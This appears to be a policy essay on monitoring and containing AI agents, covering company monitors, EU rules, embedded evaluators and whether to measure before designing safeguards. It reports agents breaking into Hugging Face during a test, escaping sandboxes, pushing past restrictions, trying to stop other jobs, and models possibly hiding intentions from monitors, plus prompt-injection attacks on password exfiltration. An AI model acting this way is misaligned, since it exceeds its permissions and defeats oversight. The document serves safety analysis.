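Google DeepMind also used data from Google's internal coding agents to build a monitor for another agent, Gemini Spark. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype monitor that reviews the coding agents' trajectories after the fact and passes suspicious cases to people. The company used it to analyse a million coding tasks. Most of the events the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or overeager behaviour, as at OpenAI. The Gemini Spark monitor lets Google respond in real time to problems such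 as accidental deletion of data.

Shah and Flynn write that Google measures the share of traffic its monitoring covers, the share of misaligned behaviour it catches, and how quickly the company responds. Their post gives no values for these measures, so readers can't tell how well the monitor works. They also don't explain how closely Gemini Spark's work resembles the coding tasks, which matters because a monitor's error rates can change with the work.

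Google used data to refine what its monitors look for, but it bases how strong they must be on the model's capabilities. Its plan has four levels of detection, which depend on how well a model could hide misbehaviour, and three levels of prevention and response, which depend on how much harm it could do. Many companies' safety frameworks follow similar logic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with frameworks that set out the tests and safeguards they intend to use as their models become more capable. Developers can test capability before release, when they have no usage data. Bengio and colleagues find important gaps in the evidence on whether the safeguards work in practice, partly, they say, because the pace of development makes it hard to collect systematic data.

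Meta, along with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, showed METR non-public evidence for its May 2026 report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, though none had editorial control over the report. The report explains that companies could also withdraw without a public announcement, and that METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. The lack of public information about Meta's safeguards is therefore poor evidence of how Meta designs them. Meta also has incidents to learn from, such as one in March, when an internal agent exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026, *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*).

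xAI has described at least one safeguard that it added after an incident. In May 2025, after someone changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok without authorisation, the company announced a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automatic systems missed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek described a monitor for its own chat service in its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model. A keyword list picks out conversations that may be unsafe, and a language model reviews them. DeepSeek tested the monitor on collections of dangerous requests, which can't show how often it stops harmless conversations in real use. Both accounts are more than a year old, and either company may since have collected much more than it has published.

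DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models. Bengio and colleagues point out that people can use and modify such models without the developer's oversight. DeepSeek can record activity on its own service but not on other people's computers, so it has no data to publish about much of its models' use.

### Who can see what an agent does

Even a developer that runs its own models may see only part of what an agent does. Srikumar and Nguyen use the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities, look up their credit histories and flag possible breaches of the rules. Suppose the bank built its agent on another company's model and uses outside services for the identity and credit checks. The records might then be divided like this:

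| Party | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Each request to its model and the reply | Which requests belong to one case, and whether an employee checks the result |
| Bank | The whole case, its employees' corrections and later complaints | How the model was trained and how it behaves for other businesses |
| Employee using the agent | The agent's messages and its recommendation | Everything its commands set off in the background |
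| Identity and credit services | The requests they receive | Why the agent made them |
| Outside researcher | Whatever the others publish | Nearly everything else |

The model provider's limits in this table are the ones Anthropic reported for its API. Measuring how often the agent wrongly turns people away would require combining the model's requests and replies with the complaints the bank receives. The model provider could improve the model if it knew about these mistakes, but may never hear of them.

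Chan's 2024 paper *Visibility into AI Agents* argues that the companies that run agents for users are well placed to monitor them, because they tend to have all of an agent's inputs and outputs. Anthropic is in this position when someone uses Claude Code, but in the example the bank runs the agent. When people run agents on their own hardware, there may be no such company. The paper suggests that the services these agents use could require proof that someone is monitoring the agents. For instance, a bank might refuse a connection from an agent without a digital signature. The paper also warns that such rules could shut out agents from unapproved companies and let whoever collects the data use it for surveillance.

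Sharing the records can be unlawful even if everyone is willing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites work showing that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises of privacy to business customers may also prevent sharing. Employers also can't see some use, because staff put work questions to AI services through their personal accounts.

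Srikumar and Nguyen conclude that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at scale. They argue that if the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool call, storing and processing the logs would become impractical, and the bank would still lack the other companies' records. It would also need experts to review the alarms. They recommend that companies record less and monitor most heavily where an agent could do the most harm. In the longer run, they want a shared format for agents' logs, with built-in privacy protections.

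This argument fits the bank better than it fits the large AI companies. OpenAI and Google monitored their own models doing their own staff's work, so they didn't need anyone else's records. Part of the argument about cost has also weakened because, as Srikumar and Nguyen mention, Anthropic's newer constitutional classifiers need much less extra computation. But cheaper computing doesn't give the bank access to another company's records, so access is likely to remain a problem for longer than cost.

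Recording less also has a drawback, because a small sample can miss rare harms. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers may log only one in every 1,000 packets (the small units in which data travel). Sampling at that rate is enough to measure common behaviour. But if 10 million trajectories included 28 harmful ones, a random sample of one in 1,000 would have less than a 3% chance of containing any of them. Concentrating on the riskiest agents avoids this problem only if the bank already knows which agents those are, which requires some usage data.

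### What the rules require

The EU AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both call for data after release, but neither requires a developer to have data on real use before designing a safeguard.

| Document | Status | Date | Before a safeguard is designed | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72 of the AI Act | Binding for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | No usage data; a monitoring plan must exist before release | Data on performance throughout the system's life |
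| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary | Underlying duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Model tests and background information, but no usage data | Information on whether the risks are still acceptable |
| NIST report | No requirements | Published in March 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The provider must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation, which must be ready before the system goes on sale. The Act's risk management rules also require providers to test the system before release and to use the monitoring data to look for further risks. A provider can therefore design the first version of a safeguard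 without usage data, but it is expected to reassess the risks once people use the system.

Monitoring under Article 72 of the EU AI Act is meant to check whether a system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so it can have little effect until those requirements apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Ordinary coding agents are probably outside these rules, as they are outside Article 14 on human oversight.

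The bank's agent would probably be covered if it assessed people's creditworthiness. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, so some of the necessary records would exist. But if the bank built the agent itself, the bank counts as the provider and must do the monitoring. It knows the cases well but little about how the model was trained or how it behaves elsewhere.

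The code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers of general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it agree to gather information after release to help them judge whether a model's risks are still acceptable. The code's suggested methods include user feedback, channels for reporting incidents, and privacy-protecting analysis of inputs and outputs. Signatories also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models for this purpose.

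Before release, signatories have to test the model and gather background information. The code suggests data on past incidents as one source, which a developer could use to design a safeguard, much as Anthropic used its incident log. The code also suggests releasing a model to approved users first and widening access based on monitoring results. Both suggestions are examples, and signatories can choose other methods. In mid-2025 Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these measures.

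NIST's report imposes no duties. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in spring 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring and that it was often unclear what to monitor. One did not know what the plan was after an anomaly had been detected. OpenAI had the same difficulty in June 2026. How people interact with AI systems made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected it. They recommend using monitoring results to improve a system's design and the tests before its next release.

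### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

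Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with "employee-like" access. Anthropic explains that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

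News reports differ on whether this access includes customer data. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data among what remains off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* mentions customer data only as something Anthropic can have removed from a published assessment. Customer data are the main record of how people use Claude. If METR can't see them, it can check how the models behave in tests and in Anthropic's own work, but it has to rely on Anthropic's account of what customers do.

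Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. NDTV reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs approval to publish. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

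OpenAI had already let outsiders test its internal monitoring. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses and had found several new ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four assessors:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
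- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

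METR's assignment could help estimate the missing false-negative rate. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR sample trajectories from the training run as well as the monitoring records, and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. But a training run may not resemble real use. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they are unlikely to produce independent data on customers.

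Critics say the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an assessor's team and choose which employees they speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and considers the assessors well chosen, but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge. He is right on the published terms, since most employees can speak to colleagues the company hasn't selected for them. The terms do, however, prevent OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

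Information from employees is harder to publish. Apollo can't use what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. This restriction could matter a great deal after an incident like the one in July, when only employees could explain why the evaluation continued.

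Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them says former colleagues are afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. One of the researchers had feared that the dismissals would end the company's relationship with METR, but their November agreement shows that the relationship continued.

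## The argument for measuring first, and the objections to it

A developer can follow all of these rules and still base its first safeguards on assumptions. Anthropic and OpenAI have each made parts of an argument for collecting data first. It has four premises:

1. A safeguard prevents harm only if the event it targets would otherwise occur.
2. Which events occur depends on the model, its users and the product together.
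3. Capability tests and reasoning do not reveal well enough which events those will be.
4. Developers can collect data on real behaviour and use before serious harm occurs.

The conclusion is that developers should wait for data before they design a safeguard, or at least revise the safeguard once they have data. A company that waits runs its agents without the safeguard in the meantime, so it depends on the data arriving before the harm. By contrast, a company that plans to revise can install a rough safeguard on the first day, and it only needs to learn something later that improves it. Most objections to the argument apply much more to waiting than to revising.

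### Events that nobody has seen

The premise that a safeguard helps only against events that would otherwise occur has to be read as a claim about chances, because buying a smoke alarm is sensible even if the house never burns down. For very harmful events, a chance too small to measure may be enough to justify a safeguard.

Suppose a company would lose $10 million if its customer database leaked, and a monitor that stops such leaks costs $10,000 a week in false alarms and lost time. The monitor pays for itself if it prevents more than one leak per 1,000 weeks. By the rule of three, the company would need 3,000 weeks without a leak, or about 58 years, to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that. A single company therefore has to rely on judgement, but a model provider with records from 1,000 similar companies could reach the same confidence in three weeks.

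*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28% per flight, so they were weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues add that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The example also supports measurement, because the warnings were data too, and were more informative than the number of successful flights.

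A low rate of harm may also result from a safeguard that is already running. If a monitor blocks every attempt to upload passwords, the list of leaks stays empty, and a designer who looks only at that list might remove the monitor as unnecessary. Developers can avoid this mistake by recording blocked attempts as well as completed ones.

### What the model, the user and the product each contribute

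In its February 2026 study, Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works. Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users switched off approvals as they gained experience. New users approved each action partly because the product's default settings required it.

These influences are hard to separate. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models, more trusting staff or a better product could each explain the fall. Anyone designing a safeguard that relies on people to intervene needs to know the cause, because people who intervene less may still be watching the agent if it makes fewer mistakes,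 but may not be if they have come to trust it.

Some events depend on the product alone. The flaw that let a project's settings take effect before the user consented would have worked with any model and any user, however careful. For most of what agents do, though, the premise is well supported, and it explains why a designer can't predict what will happen in use by testing the model alone.

### The case for hard boundaries

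If a designer limits what an agent can reach, it may not matter that tests and reasoning are poor at predicting what the agent will do. Anthropic makes this case in its account of how it contains Claude. It divides risk into the chance of a failure and the damage a failure could do, which it calls the "blast radius". Anthropic argues that better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of a failure, but that the possible damage grows as agents become more capable and gain access to more systems.

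Limiting the damage a mistake can do makes it less important to know precisely how likely the mistake is. Suppose a designer knows only that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 tasks end in a destructive mistake. If the agent works on a copy of a project and can destroy at most eight hours of work, the expected loss is between 0.3 and 29 seconds of work per task. Few companies would need a study before accepting that. If the same mistake could destroy a database worth $10 million, the expected loss would be between $100 and $10,000 per task, and the company would need a much better estimate before deciding whether to run the agent.

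A boundary can also work regardless of what causes the failure. Passwords that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether the danger comes from a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Defences that rely on the model's behaviour are weaker against an attacker who keeps trying. On one prompt-injection benchmark, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt them. Anthropic therefore advises developers to design containment first and then work on the model's behaviour.

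The case grows stronger as models improve. Anthropic observes that more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. A list of past accidents is a poor guide to these methods. Sometimes the safest boundary is not to release a model at all. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released. A company can make such a decision without knowing how often its customers' agents would go wrong.

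However, every opening in a boundary depends on a prediction of how it will be used. When Anthropic approved its own service as a destination for Claude Cowork, it in effect predicted that nobody would misuse any of the service's functions.

File permissions require similar predictions. Claude Cowork can be allowed to read a folder, to read and write in it, or to read and write without deleting. An agent that can't delete a contract may still be able to overwrite it with nonsense. To choose the right permission, a designer has to know how often people need the agent to delete or change files, and how often it changes the wrong ones.

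The designer also has to predict whether people will tolerate the restriction. Anthropic reported that by August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks altogether or turned off approval prompts for commands. Approval prompts are not containment, but people who could switch off a sandbox would probably do so if it kept them from working.

Containment therefore reduces the need for data on how agents misbehave, but developers still need to know what people use agents for. This makes measuring first easier, because a developer can ask future users which files and services they need before anyone runs the agent.

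### Whether the data can come before the harm

Data on misbehaviour are harder to collect safely. A developer may test a system on a million inputs and then release it to users who send it billions, so the worst failure may first appear in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a way to estimate how bad that failure will be without observing it. Researchers score the severity of each test result, then extrapolate the trend in the highest scores to the number of inputs they expect after release.

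Suppose the worst score is 4 among 1,000 test inputs, 5 among 10,000 and 6 among 100,000. If it keeps rising by one point with every tenfold increase in inputs, the worst score among a billion inputs will be about 10. Earlier research found that such forecasts are often accurate, and the 2026 paper presents a method for training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. But the forecast can fail if real use includes a rare kind of input that the tests lacked. For instance, tests of agents working alone would not predict what 1,200 agents might do with a shared message board.

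Researchers can instead test more of the inputs that are likely to cause failures, but the paper warns that deliberately causing severe failures may be dangerous even during evaluation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so the attempt to collect data led to the harm. This is the clearest counterexample to the premise that measurement can come first, and it shows why dangerous tests need containment before they start.

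A model might also hide what it would do, which would make its record look better than the truth. Collecting more of the same data would not correct this. If a model can plan without revealing its intentions to the monitors, a clean record in internal use is much weaker evidence of how it would behave. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI has to deal with this problem. According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, the assessment will examine the models' record in internal use, whether training encouraged them to work covertly against their developers, and whether strong tests bring such behaviour out.

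Data can also go out of date. Records of OpenAI's earlier models would have been a bad basis for containing the long-running model, which kept trying when the earlier ones usually gave up. To establish with 95% confidence that an event occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions, a developer needs about 300,000 sessions in which it never occurs. At 10,000 sessions a day, that takes a month, which is half the model's time in service if the developer replaces it every two months.

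For an event that happens once in 1,000 sessions, the same developer would expect about ten cases on the first day. Measuring first is therefore realistic for common accidents that each do little harm. For rare events, a developer usually has to install a safeguard first and then improve it with whatever data is available.

### The dispute over staged deployment

In staged deployment, a developer first releases a system to a few monitored users, then widens access as it finds and fixes problems. OpenAI cites its long-running model as a success for this approach because limited internal use exposed problems before more people had access. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. OpenAI made the first version of the new safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This applies the policy of revising safeguards as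 data arrive.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for publishing what happened. He also accepts the main argument for releasing systems in stages, that small increases in capability can produce warnings before a catastrophe. But he objects to how OpenAI responded to the warning. In his view, the model puts completing its task above its instructions and the user's obvious wishes, and OpenAI mostly got better at catching the results. He thinks training the model to remember instructions may have helped, but doubts that forgetting was the real problem.

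Suppose a single tendency can cause 100 kinds of failure, and a limited release reveals 20 of them. If the developer repairs only those 20, the other 80 remain, even though its tests may now show no failures. Removing the tendency would make all 100 less common. Removing it would matter more in a more capable model, which could fail in ways the earlier model was too weak to.

OpenAI could investigate which of these it had achieved by testing the model in situations unlike the original failures and counting every attempt to get past a restriction, including those the monitor stopped. A large fall in attempts would be good evidence against Mowshowitz's objection. OpenAI's published replay result measures how many misaligned actions the safeguards caught, not whether the model attempted fewer. OpenAI has shown that a limited release can find problems that tests miss, but it has not shown that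 it removed the cause in this case.

Mowshowitz is less clear about what the company should have done. He suggests that if such behaviour is common, the right response might be to abandon the training run and start again, though he acknowledges that this currently looks like an unreasonable standard. A developer that doesn't know what caused the behaviour might also repeat the mistake in the new run. In the meantime, detecting more of the attempts reduces harm. Mowshowitz supports detection as one layer of defence but objects to treating it as a lasting solution.

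He also points out that the models known to have escaped their sandboxes mostly did so to report that they had finished a task. People learned of the escapes from the models' own messages. If a model escaped for another reason, a limited release might not reveal it.

Staged deployment also assumes that the developer can contain the system before the first stage begins. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes during research, monitoring them closely and testing them during internal use, and adding protections against misuse at public release. Under this plan, the company relies on containment when it knows least about how a new model behaves.

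### How much evidence a rule needs

Governments have to decide whether to wait for evidence before they regulate AI. In September 2024, during a debate over a California bill on AI safety, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that "highly committal policy" should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that major laws based on a poor understanding of the risks might do more harm than good, but they also called for more transparency and for monitoring of harm after release.

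Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure or have never happened before leave little data. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation.

Casper and colleagues criticise the 2024 statement for omitting the company ties of five of its 17 authors. A note was later added to the statement saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations. Those ties are a reason to examine the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

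The more useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone a ban. But it is a reason to introduce a reporting requirement sooner, because the reports would reduce the uncertainty.

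They propose 15 such measures, including reports on how people use a system after release, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared in February 2025, only the EU required reports from monitoring after release. They expect these measures to cost developers much less than substantive rules, although a requirement to commission outside risk assessments would cost more than filling in a form.

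A company that isn't required to measure may have a reason not to. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers advise companies to be careful about documenting dangers, because opponents can use the documents in court. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Whatever the court decides, a company that keeps careful incident records gives its opponents more evidence than one that never looked for incidents. If every developer had to keep such records, none could gain a legal advantage by ignoring problems.

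The disagreement has since narrowed. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) announced a paper in *Science* by 20 scholars, several of whom had co-written the 2024 statement. The scholars warned that calls for evidence can serve as an excuse for inaction, and recommended that governments require companies to disclose more about their safety practices and increase monitoring after release. Both groups now support rules that produce evidence, but they still differ somewhat on how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what developers can do.

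The distinction also applies to safeguards inside a company. Logging is like a reporting requirement because it interrupts work very little and produces the missing data. Blocking an action is more like a ban, but a developer can remove a bad block within a day, while a legislature may take years to repeal a bad law. A developer therefore needs much less evidence to try a block than a government needs to pass a ban.

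### Two laboratories with the same model

Two hypothetical laboratories run the same model, each for 500 sessions a day. In the open laboratory, agents can use the internet and the company's shared computers, and staff review a complete log that the agents can't alter. In the sealed laboratory, agents work on copies of projects in virtual machines without internet access, and nobody records what they do, so staff see only the finished work.

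Suppose that once in 1,000 sessions, an agent tidying up tries to stop a colleague's computing job. The open laboratory has one such accident every two days. After two weeks it has recorded about seven, and its staff write a rule that prevents 80% of them. It ends the year with about 42 accidents instead of 182. The sealed laboratory has none, because its agents can't reach anyone else's jobs.

This accident supports the premise that developers can collect data before serious harm, as long as each accident stays small, which isn't guaranteed. At Anthropic, auto mode blocked an attempt by Claude to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (units of running software on a shared cluster) and delete jobs that were training models. The accident also counts against the premise that reasoning reveals too little. The sealed laboratory's designers knew without an incident log that agents shouldn't stop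 other people's jobs, though they gave up whatever useful work the agents could have done on the shared computers.

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a document that both laboratories give to their agents, telling the agents to send out the company's passwords. Willison worries more about such attacks than about accidental damage. The open laboratory has no earlier attack in its log to learn from, and the first one may succeed. In the sealed laboratory, the agent has no passwords and no connection for sending them. An attacker might still get the agent to hide a flaw in its finished code, and the laboratory would have no record of how the flaw got there.

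The attack shows that serious harm can occur before data are available, and that tests can sometimes provide information that ordinary use does not. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent, so it is safer to count 72 trials than 720. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the success rate.

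The same test can't show how much auto mode contributed, because only about 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models without it. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded when the agent had full access and about 6% when OpenAI's monitor reviewed its actions. Anthropic paid for the comparison, and OpenAI has since updated its monitor. Still, such different results suggest that the open laboratory's risk would depend greatly on which model it ran.

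Finally, suppose both laboratories install an upgraded model, and the share of sessions in which an agent keeps trying after it meets a restriction rises from 1% to 3%. In the open laboratory, the daily count of such attempts rises from about five to about 15, which would stand out within a day or two if anyone compared the figures. But the agents have wide access, so one of those early attempts could do serious damage. The sealed laboratory's boundary stops most of the attempts, but its staff don't know about them and may learn of the change only when an agent gets out.

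Only the model changed in the upgrade, which supports the premise that events depend on the model as well as on the users and the product. The upgrade also weakens the premise that data can be collected before harm occurs, because the old model's records no longer describe the risk. The open laboratory at least has a baseline, so it can notice the change.

Logs and containment are worth combining because they tend to fail in different circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that a safety technique is especially valuable if its failures are not highly correlated with those of the others. Two safeguards that each miss 10% of harmful events will both miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same events. This could happen if the sandbox and the recorder ran on the same machine, since an agent that took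 over that machine could defeat both.

The sealed laboratory could add a recorder on a separate machine without giving its agents any new access. Adding strict containment would be harder for the open laboratory, because its staff already rely on the access its agents have. It could start by checking its logs to see which connections the agents use for ordinary work, then closing the rest.
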